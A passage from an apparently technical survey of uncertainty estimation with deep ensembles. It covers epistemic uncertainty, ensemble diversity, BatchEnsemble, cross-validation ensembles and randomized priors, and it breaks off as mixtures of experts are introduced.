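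New data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose rain is a 50/50 event and a warning light depends on it, but nobody knows whether the light comes on for rain or for dry weather. Before anyone looks at the light, knowing how it works would not help to predict rain, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. Once someone sees that the light is on, knowing how it works would settle the question. The forecast is still 50/50, but the uncertainty is now all epistemic. Young found a smaller increase in a simulation with two hypotheses that agreed throughout the training range and differed outside it. As the number of training examples rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the range rose at every step, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

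Young argues that many systems rely on the literal definition, even if "reducible" was only ever meant as reducible by some kind of data. An active-learning system that responds to disagreement by sampling more from the same source relies on that source containing the answer. Young proposes three categories instead of two: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would remove.

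Researchers disagree about whether this calls for abandoning the old distinction. As Alamri and colleagues recount, Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that the distinction is meaningful, and Bickford Smith and colleagues find it too crude to describe what can and cannot change. Sale and colleagues defend it and blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical frameworks.

### Whether members resemble posterior draws

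In the noisy two-region example, true posterior draws would give the right answer. Half would predict 0.9 at input 1 and half 0.1, and their mutual information would be 0.368. In practice, separately trained networks may or may not behave like this.

The members of a deep ensemble are not, strictly speaking, draws from the posterior. McAfee and Barnes explain that training a network with a standard penalty on large weights amounts to finding a local maximum of the posterior. Each member is therefore at a local maximum, whereas random draws would also include other points, in proportion to their probability. Adding more members does not make the ensemble converge to the posterior. McAfee and Barnes also note that methods guaranteed to converge have not beaten ordinary deep ensembles in practice, so the theoretical mismatch alone does not show that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are bad.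 Young proves two theorems about when these estimates are bad.

The collapse theorem concerns networks that train on a long stream of simulated tasks instead of one dataset. In Young's experiment, each task had its own hidden bit. A network received 12 coin flips from input 0 and had to predict the label at input 1, which matched the bit 90% of the time. The flips carried no information about the bit, so predicting 0.5 minimised the expected loss, and training pushed every network towards that prediction.

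After 10 training steps, the mutual information of eight such networks was 0.231 nats, which reflected only their random starting weights. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035. The true value was 0.368 at both points. The trained networks' prediction of 0.5 was calibrated, and its total entropy of 0.693 was correct. But the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty counted almost all of that entropy as noise, even though a few labels from input 1 would have removed most of the epistemic part.

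The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the ideal prediction, that this prediction alone minimises the expected loss, and that training approaches it from every random start. It also requires a disagreement measure, such as mutual information, that is bounded, continuous and zero when all members agree. Networks trained across many tasks come closest to meeting these conditions. A deep ensemble trained on one fixed dataset usually doesn't meet them, because its training loss hardly constrains its predictions far from the data. So the experiment is not evidence that ordinary deep ensembles will converge to false agreement in unfamiliar regions.

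**The inflation theorem** is closer to that ordinary case, though it covers only linear models with more weights than training examples. Take a model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example, $x = (1, 0)$ with outcome 3. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $w_2$ has no effect on the training loss. For the new input $(1, 2)$, each member predicts $3 + 2w_2$, where $w_2$ is still its starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the members' predictions is $4\alpha^2$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 therefore raises the variance from 0.04 to 4, even though the data and the fit to them stay the same.

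In general, the variance at a new input $x_\star$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x_\star\rVert^2$$

where $Px_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in directions the training inputs do not cover. A Bayesian whose prior gave each weight a variance of $\tau^2$ would get $\tau^2\lVert Px_\star\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is thus wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and it matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

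Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from the inflation theorem. The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so as long as the prior treats all weights alike, the ensemble ranks inputs by variance exactly as the Bayesian posterior would. That ranking is enough to choose which cases to send to a person, but computing an interval requires the variance itself.

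The theorem also assumes noiseless data, training until convergence and no penalty on large weights. In the two-weight example, even a small penalty gradually shrinks $w_2$ to zero in every member, so all the members predict about 3 for the input $(1, 2)$, although the data contain no information about $w_2$. If training stops early, part of the initial spread remains. Real ensembles combine penalties, early stopping and starting scales in different ways, so Young places them somewhere between collapse and inflation.

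How much of this applies to deep networks depends partly on their width. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) shows that in extremely wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights, the function computed by the untrained network carries over into the trained network's predictions. Under this linear approximation, random initialization is the only source of variation between training runs. Networks of normal width learn new features during training, so the linear formula does not hold exactly for them. Neither theorem shows how far a particular ensemble's estimate is from the truth.

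### Errors that all members share

Even perfect posterior draws cover only models that the chosen architecture can represent. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) attributes epistemic uncertainty to the gap between reality and the best model of the chosen type, the randomness of training, and the particular sample of training data. Deep ensembles miss the last of these if they don't resample the training data. *Position* argues that common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty also ignore bias (systematic error).

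Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how much this leaves out. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because texts can continue in several ways. Everything above that floor is loss that a better model could avoid, and it splits as follows:

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

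Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's loss and $E$ is the floor. The visible part is what the ensemble gains by combining its members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine them by averaging log probabilities, so this gain measures the members' disagreement and depends only on their predictions. The invisible part is the ensemble's remaining loss above the floor. In an extreme case, the members all ignore the context and predict every word at its overall frequency. They are calibrated and agree perfectly, so all their ignorance looks like noise.

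Across 72 comparisons of public language models, disagreement fell slowly as the models grew, and the ignorance that disagreement misses fell faster. For one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 31% and the missed ignorance by about 42%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the models' total ignorance. The size of that share depends on the error floor, which has to be estimated, and with some estimates the share barely grows.

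In small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, disagreement changed little after an early phase of training, however much more text the models saw, which bears on the claim that disagreement shrinks with more data. Disagreement did better as a way of ranking parts of a text. In the larger public models, it was a better guide than a single model's entropy to where the avoidable loss, measured against a fixed reference model, was highest.

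### The frequentist reading

One reply to these objections gives up the claim that members are posterior draws and justifies their disagreement in another way. Frequentist statistics asks how much an estimate would change if one repeated the whole procedure, including collecting the data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect this to mutual information. For two classes and a large dataset, they show that the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

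$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)$ is the variance of its estimate over repeated datasets. The approximation works well in simple cases. For two members that predict 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.020 nats, the same as the exact value to three decimals. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ means that a given variance counts about five times as much around a probability of 0.05 as around 0.5.

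A bootstrap can estimate that variance, since it comes from repeated sampling. Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information between bootstrap-trained models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. In their experiments, they give the training examples random weights instead of dropping some, so every network still sees all the data.

They then divide the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. To measure both parts, they make 25 reweighted versions of a dataset and train 25 networks on each version. For ImageNet, they make 10 versions and train 10 networks on each. The table shows the average size of the resampling part and of an ordinary deep ensemble's mutual information, both relative to the seed part.

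| Dataset | Training examples | Resampling part | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (images) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| AG News (articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The seed part was larger on every dataset, and deep ensembles reproduced it well, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across test inputs. Adding the two parts gives a rough idea of how much a deep ensemble misses. The ensemble captured almost 90% of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin-lesion dataset, which had few training images.

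Jain and Bates take this as a theoretical justification for deep ensembles, but their proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its parameters. Under those conditions, a large dataset has one best fit, which every seed should find, so the seed part of the estimate should be close to zero. In the experiments, it was most of the total. Deep ensembles capture only this seed part, which arises because neural networks violate the proof's assumptions. The proof therefore supports only the part of the estimate that deep ensembles leave out. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

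The experiments still show that disagreement between seeds is too large to dismiss as numerical noise, and that on large datasets a bootstrap adds little to it. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may therefore reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. That may hold for the variation between seeds, but a bigger ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. The theorem also does not cover Young's two-region example, in which the data do not determine the answer at input 1 and resampling them cannot help.

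### Random prior functions

Since the starting weights influence how much members disagree, one can choose that influence deliberately. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build each member by adding the outputs of two networks. One, the prior function, has random weights that never change, and the other is trained so that the sum fits the data. The members agree where there are data, because the trainable network compensates for the prior function, but elsewhere their different prior functions keep their predictions apart.

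For linear models with Gaussian noise, this gives exact posterior draws. One draws weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, adds fresh noise to the training outcomes to get $\tilde y_i$, and finds the correction $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(\tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta} + f_\theta)(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ the prior variance of each weight. The sum $\tilde\theta + \theta$ is then one draw from the posterior. The penalty applies only to the correction, so it pulls each member towards its own random prior and not towards zero. In the two-weight example, $w_2$ keeps the value drawn from the prior, and the members' variance at the new input is the Bayesian one.

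Osband and colleagues tested the method on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. One task was a chain of left-or-right decisions. Each move to the right carried a small penalty, and only an agent that went right every time received the reward of 1. A bootstrap ensemble that has never seen a reward can learn to predict zero everywhere, and then nothing prompts the agent to explore. With prior functions, at least one member is likely to predict a reward in an unvisited place, which leads the agent to explore it. On chains of up to 60 steps, only the ensembles with prior functions kept learning as the chains grew longer. On a harder task, swinging up a pole attached to a cart, they were the only method compared that ever earned a positive reward.

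These results show that maintaining disagreement between members away from the data can be very useful for exploration. They don't show that the amount of disagreement is right for a deep network, because an agent can explore well with a badly scaled estimate. The user still has to choose the scale of the prior functions, as with any Bayesian prior. The method would probably not prevent the collapse in Young's experiment either, because the networks there trained on predictions at the query itself, so the trainable part would learn to cancel the prior function.

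### Varying the assumed shift

Credal ensembles change both how the members differ and how one measures the difference. A credal set is a set of probability distributions considered possible, used in place of a single distribution. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between members trained from different random seeds mainly reflects the randomness of optimisation. Its method, CreDRO, instead trains each member for a different possible distribution shift.

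In CreDRO, each member of the ensemble computes its loss on a training batch and learns from a different share of the examples, chosen from the hardest down. With five members, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. Learning only from the hardest half trains a member for conditions in which difficult cases are more common. For a new input, CreDRO takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all the distributions within these limits.

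A single outlier can greatly increase the credal measure. Suppose 19 of 20 members give an event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. The mutual information is 0.062 nats, while the credal measure is 0.368, the same as if ten members had given 0.9 and ten had given 0.2. This sensitivity is useful if the outlier represents a shift that could really happen, but it overstates the uncertainty if the outlier is just a badly trained network.

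Wang and colleagues point out that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can't be checked against true values, because none exist, so they test whether the estimates are higher for unfamiliar images. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher value than a random familiar one. They trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and used images from CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones. A standard deep ensemble with mutual information as the measure scored 90.6%. Changing either the training or the measure alone raised the score to 91.6%, and changing both raised it to 92.5%. On photographs of house numbers, the ensemble with both changes scored 97.4%, compared with 94.8% for the standard one.

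A more realistic test of distribution shift used tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the training data. When the images with the highest estimated uncertainty were set aside, CreDRO was the most accurate of the three methods compared on the remaining images.

The gains are consistent but modest, and it's not clear that the range of assumed shifts explains them, since detection scores hardly changed when the most extreme member learned from 90% of each batch instead of 50%. Focusing on hard examples is also a drawback if some are hard only because their labels are wrong, although with 20% of the training labels wrong, CreDRO still beat a version that picked examples at random. More fundamentally, the method can only emphasise examples that it has, so in the two-region example, reweighting the data at input 0 would reveal nothing about input 1.

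### A test on El Niño forecasts

McAfee and Barnes also used their El Niño forecasts to test how disagreement and average entropy behave under a gradual shift. Their climate simulations covered 1850 to 2100, with high future greenhouse gas emissions. They trained three of their 100-network ensembles, one on the years up to 1949, one up to 2024 and one up to 2098. The networks used three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict which of four states, from La Niña (the cool phase) to El Niño, would follow. The test data came from 25 separate runs of the same climate model.

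They measured aleatoric uncertainty as the members' average entropy and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of their probabilities. On test data from before 1950, both measures behaved as expected. Average entropy rose with forecast length and was high for forecasts that ran through the northern spring, which climate scientists have long found hard to predict. Disagreement between members was lowest in the ensemble with the most training data and highest in the one with the least. This fits the idea that data reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas disagreement was nearly constant in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' small language models.

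The networks' forecasts got worse from the early to middle 21st century onwards, as the simulated climate changed. Disagreement between members also rose, starting around 2040, and it rose more in the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later decades than in the one that had. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of unfamiliar conditions.

Average entropy did not give the same warning. It fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, meaning that the individual networks became more confident as their errors grew. A user who relied on it alone would have trusted these less accurate forecasts more. The outcomes had not become easier to predict, or accuracy would have improved. Average entropy is calculated from the networks' own predictions, so it too becomes less reliable when the inputs are unfamiliar.

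Disagreement was a poor guide to how much worse the forecasts became. It grew most for short-range forecasts, but the loss grew more, in relative terms, for forecasts five to ten months ahead. Disagreement also rose by similar amounts whatever the starting conditions, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña. The variance of the members' probabilities equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging them, so its rise measured exactly how much more averaging helped, but not how large the remaining error was.

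## Where differences between members come from, and when they vanish

Averaging the members of an ensemble gains nothing if they all make the same predictions. How much the members differ depends on how they are trained, and some common shortcuts can produce members that hardly differ.

### What diversity is

An ensemble's diversity is how much its members' predictions differ on average over many inputs, while disagreement is how much they differ on a single input. Neither measures accuracy, since classifiers that guess at random are very diverse but predict no better than chance.

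Researchers have proposed dozens of diversity measures, and a well-known comparison found none that tracked ensemble performance better than the rest. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derive the measure from the loss instead. Apart from noise in the outcome,

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

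Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs, and variance is how much a member's prediction changes from run to run. For squared error, diversity is the spread of the members around their mean, averaged over inputs and runs. The same form holds for the negative log-likelihood if the ensemble averages log probabilities instead of probabilities.

More diversity doesn't always improve an ensemble, even though the diversity term has a minus sign. Suppose two members both predict 20 degrees, and 20 is right. Pushing them to 15 and 25 raises the diversity from 0 to 25, but also raises their average squared error by 25, so the ensemble is no better. Wood and colleagues conclude that one should trade diversity off against bias and variance rather than maximise it.

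For squared error, suppose each member's prediction has variance $V$ over training runs on the same data, and any two members' predictions have correlation $\rho$. The expected diversity of $M$ members is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)(1 - \rho)\,V$$

With five members and $V = 1$, this is 0.8 if the members vary independently and 0.08 if $\rho$ is 0.9. Diversity can vanish either because $\rho$ is close to 1 or because $V$ is close to 0. Members that share most of their weights vary together, which pushes $\rho$ towards 1. Separately trained networks vary independently, but $V$ is small if every run arrives at nearly the same predictions.

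### Five sources of diversity

| Source | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Starting weights and order of examples | All the training data |
| Bootstrap samples | Also which examples each member sees | About 63% of the distinct examples each |
| Cross-validation folds | Also which part of the data each member misses | Most of the training data |
| Dropout at test time | Which units are switched off | All the weights |
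| BatchEnsemble | A few scaling factors per layer | The main weights and the data |

For neural networks, bootstrap samples usually cost more in lost training data than they bring in variety.

### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation estimates how well a model does on unseen data by splitting the data into, say, five parts, or folds, and training five networks, holding out a different fold each time. Averaging the five networks' predictions then needs no further training. nnU-Net, a widely used program for medical image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which organ or tumour), does this by default.

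In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 segmentation studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those ten had used cross-validation folds instead. To test whether this matters, Kirscher and colleagues trained five networks each way on three datasets in which several experts had marked every image. The table gives the cross-validation result first and the deep ensemble's second, with all values multiplied by 100.

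| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the experts' consensus (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Match between uncertainty and expert disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

The deep ensembles were about as accurate as the cross-validation ensembles and better calibrated on all three datasets. They also ranked likely failures slightly better, though none of those differences was statistically significant. On two of the datasets, the cross-validation ensembles were about one point better at showing where the experts disagreed. Neither kind was consistently better on images from other hospitals or with unusual pathologies. Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for deciding which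 cases to send to a person, and cross-validation ensembles for showing where an image is ambiguous.

However, the comparison varies both the amount of training data and whether members share it. Each cross-validation network was trained on a different 80% of the data, while each deep ensemble member was trained on all of it, so some of the calibration advantage may come from more training data. Training a deep ensemble on one fixed 80% would separate the two effects. Also, experts disagree mostly because images are ambiguous, so matching their disagreement doesn't make an ensemble better at detecting what it hasn't learned.

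### Members that share weights

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time. Every run uses the same trained weights, so the runs are variations on one solution.

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, gives each member slightly more freedom. All members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Its weight matrix is

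$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The price is that a member can strengthen or weaken a whole input or output but cannot change connections one at a time. Take the four weights that connect two inputs to two outputs. The ratio $w_{11}w_{22}/(w_{12}w_{21})$ is the same for every member, because the scaling factors cancel.

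*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and five random seeds. It also tested them on heavily corrupted versions of the images.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Mutual information | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Mutual information, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | – | 55.8% | 32.3% | – |
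| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.022 | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.037 | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.002 | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble did about as well as a single network, and its members disagreed about a twentieth as much as those of the deep ensemble. Dropout's calibration was between that of the single network and that of the deep ensemble, but dropout did not help distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The probability of ranking a random house number as more unfamiliar than a random CIFAR-10 image was 88.4% for dropout, 88.8% for BatchEnsemble, 89.3% for the single network and 92.4% for the deep ensemble.

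To see why, Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small network with four BatchEnsemble members on handwritten digits. The members chose the same class for almost every image, even unfamiliar ones, and their weights were nearly identical. This is the case where $\rho$ is close to 1. The restricted form of the weights allows this collapse but doesn't force it, since rescaling units in several layers can still change a network's predictions a lot.

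Wen and colleagues had reported much better results with larger networks and 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the larger networks but did not repeat the experiment at that scale.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion for tabular data and time series. Across seven datasets, ten-member BatchEnsembles estimated uncertainty about as well as ten-member deep ensembles. This similarity is weak evidence on some of the datasets, such as the vowel-sound classification task, where all the methods, including the single network, performed about equally well on unshifted data.

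The California housing data are more informative. Blørstad and colleagues created a shift by moving cases with extreme values of two influential features from the training set to the test set. The root mean squared error of both ensembles rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while the errors of dropout and the single network rose to about 0.54. The variance between the BatchEnsemble members' means rose from 0.001 to 0.073, so these members had not collapsed into one model.

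The deep ensemble's variance between means rose much further, to 0.386, but this was not obviously an advantage. Its average predicted variance was 0.417, roughly thirteen times its squared error, while BatchEnsemble's was 0.111, roughly three times its own squared error. The deep ensemble still had a slightly better likelihood, so a few extreme cases may dominate these averages.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble members have less room to differ in image networks because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the collapse on handwritten digits, where the network didn't reuse weights this way. *Embedded Ensembles* (2022) offers a more general account, showing that very wide networks using BatchEnsemble, or a version of dropout, can train in two regimes. The members either behave almost independently or resemble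 small perturbations of one model. Both 2026 results could therefore be right, but neither experiment tested which regime its networks were in. Anyone using BatchEnsemble should measure how much its members disagree before relying on it.

### Separately trained networks that agree

Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as points on a road network. Each layer updates the information about a point, or node, by combining it with information from its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ordinary deep ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. They measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the true outcomes than a single network did.

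The likelihood gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of image models. Vieira and colleagues then created a distribution shift on their two largest node datasets by testing on nodes whose neighbours have many links to each other. On the regression dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but the likelihood gain stayed below 3% there and below 1% on the classification dataset.

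Most of this small gain came from better point predictions. On two of the three regression datasets, combining the ensemble's mean with the variance from one randomly chosen member gave almost the same likelihood as the full ensemble.

The members had found different weights that compute nearly the same function, which is the case where $V$ is small. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which would be surprising if the weights were alike.

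Vieira and colleagues explain this by the way graph networks smooth their predictions. They measure smoothness by the energy, the sum over all links of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. Suppose an unlabelled node lies between two labelled nodes with values 0 and 2, and every member fits those labels exactly. If a member predicts $u$ for the middle node, its energy is

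$$u^2 + (2-u)^2 = 2 + 2(u-1)^2$$

The lowest possible energy is 2, at $u = 1$. If the members' average energy is at most 2.5, the variance of their predictions for $u$ is at most 0.25. The theorem extends this to any graph in which each connected part has a labelled node. Members can disagree strongly only if their predictions are less smooth than they could be given the labels, or if some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

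An ensemble whose members disagree little can still estimate uncertainty well. On the larger regression dataset without a shift, the ensemble's intervals had almost the right coverage because each member had learned the noise level well. But on a road-traffic dataset, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 2.39, much worse than the 1.37 from always predicting the training mean and variance. A Bayesian version of the same type of network scored 1.32. So although smoothing limits disagreement, it can't fully explain why the ensemble failed on the traffic data, as Vieira and colleagues acknowledge.

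### Would one larger network do as well?

Even when members disagree, their disagreement may not add anything that a better single network lacks. Abe and colleagues give two main arguments for this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*.

Disagreement between members usually rises on shifted data, but so does the members' own uncertainty. To test what disagreement adds, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. Across thirteen ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, disagreement on the familiar and shifted images then differed by at most a few percentage points. Overall disagreement had risen because the shifted data contained more images on which individual members were already uncertain.

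This pattern may not always hold. In McAfee and Barnes's long-range El Niño forecasts, disagreement rose even though average entropy did not. The comparison is indirect, because they did not match forecasts by average uncertainty.

The other argument concerns performance. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, 0.084. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set on which networks do worse, both scored 0.210. Both also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

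A network's accuracy on ordinary data predicts its accuracy on shifted data quite well. Ensembles, including those of different architectures, followed the same trend as single networks, and so did dropout and BatchEnsemble. An ensemble that is more accurate on ordinary data is usually more accurate on shifted data too, but no more so than a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary data.

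Ovadia and colleagues earlier tested whether ensembles do better just because they contain more weights. They doubled the number of filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer of their CIFAR-10 networks. When the test images had medium or strong corruption, the larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that size alone did not explain why ensembles were better calibrated.

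The two results conflict less than they seem to, for several reasons:

- Doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights. The ensemble it was up against had ten networks, so the control did not match it in size.
- Ovadia and colleagues asked whether a larger network improves under shift. Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary data, and asked whether it also matched it under shift.
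- Ovadia and colleagues used artificial corruptions of increasing strength. Abe and colleagues mainly used newly collected images, with corruptions as an additional test.
- Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration by ECE. Abe and colleagues found that a network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicts its ECE on shifted data, so they had to use another calibration measure for their comparison.

Together, the experiments suggest that a larger network can replace an ensemble, but that making a network larger doesn't guarantee this. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

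Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), two of whom had worked on the original paper, later gave the objection theoretical support in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random feature models, which are networks with random, fixed early layers and a trained last layer. If each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. An ensemble and a single large model with the same finite number of weights in total also make similar predictions.

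The average of all possible members is the infinitely wide model, so the variance between members is the expected squared distance from one member to that model. This variance measures how much the prediction would change with a larger model, which may differ from how much it would change with more data.

The theorem covers regression with little or no penalty on large weights, and models that do not learn their own features. Dern and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in ordinary neural networks. A single large model that matches an ensemble may not save computation. Wood and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which diverse ensembles needed less computation than single large models to generalise equally well.

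### When an ensemble pays off

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, relate the benefit of an ensemble to a ratio that is easy to measure. They divide the share of inputs on which two members choose different classes by the members' average error rate. For an ensemble that decides by majority vote among $K$ classes, they prove that

$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \text{relative reduction in error} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{ratio} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

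The proof assumes, roughly, that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong, which held in their tests.

Suppose the members of a two-class ensemble are wrong 10% of the time. If two members differ on 4% of inputs, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.4, and voting can reduce the error to 6% at best. If they differ on 15%, the ratio is 1.5, and voting must reduce the error to 5% or less. With ten classes, the lower bound guarantees an improvement only when the ratio is above about 1.44. Two trained networks and some labelled held-out data are enough to estimate the ratio roughly and judge whether a third network is likely to be worth training.

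In experiments with random feature models, the ratio and the benefit both peaked when the models were just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, then fell as the models grew larger. Image networks that fitted all their training data also gained less from voting than those that didn't. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, kept their full benefit, because a tree stops growing once it fits its data.

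This counts against ensembling large pretrained models. Theisen and colleagues fine-tuned 25 copies of the language model BERT on seven tasks, and the ratio was below 1 on all of them, even though the copies had been pretrained separately. Practitioners usually start every member from the same pretrained model, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that such members tend to settle into the same region of low loss, which leaves them with too little diversity for a meaningful improvement.

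The ratio depends only on the number of errors, and an ensemble can improve its probabilities more than its accuracy. In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, the deep ensemble made 19% fewer errors than a single network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but its calibration error was 79% lower.

### What the members cost

The table compares the costs with those of one network. Its figures for deep ensembles and dropout at prediction time follow Ovadia and colleagues.

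| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, $M$ members | $M$ | $M$ times | $M$ times |
| Cross-validation ensemble, $M$ folds | $M$, each on part of the data | $M$ times | $M$ times |
| Monte Carlo dropout, $k$ runs | 1 | 1 | $k$ times |
| BatchEnsemble, $M$ members | 1 | Slightly over 1 in large networks | About $M$ times |

Dropout needs less training and memory than an ensemble, but not necessarily less computation per prediction. Ovadia and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 dropout network 128 times per prediction, while their ensemble needed ten runs, one for each member. However, most of the benefit of the dropout runs came from the first few.

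BatchEnsemble still has to pass every member's version of the input through each layer, but it can process them all in one batch, which saves time on parallel hardware. The memory saving depends on the size of the network. Blørstad and colleagues used a small network to predict income from census data. A single model had 4,610 weights, a BatchEnsemble of ten had 7,584 and a deep ensemble of ten had 46,100.

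Most of a deep ensemble's benefit comes from its first five members, and Ovadia and colleagues found that this also holds on corrupted images. Someone who already has five networks from cross-validation would still have to train five more to build such an ensemble, which may be why so many of the segmentation studies used their cross-validation networks instead.

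## Mixtures of experts: dividing the inputs among models

Unlike the members of an ensemble, which differ only as a by-product of training, the models in a mixture of experts differ by design. Each expert learns mainly from the inputs for which the gate gives it a high weight.

The method began as a way to reduce interference between subtasks. When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes that help with one can worsen its performance on another. With separate experts, the changes stay within the expert that handles the subtask. One early system needed someone to divide the training data into subtasks first. Another learned the division itself, but its error function did not encourage the experts to specialise. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed error functions that encourage specialisation.

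### Three error functions

Whether experts specialise depends on the error function that they minimise. Take one training example with outcome $y$, expert predictions $\mu_k$ and gate weights $g_k$ that add up to 1. Jacobs and colleagues compare three functions:

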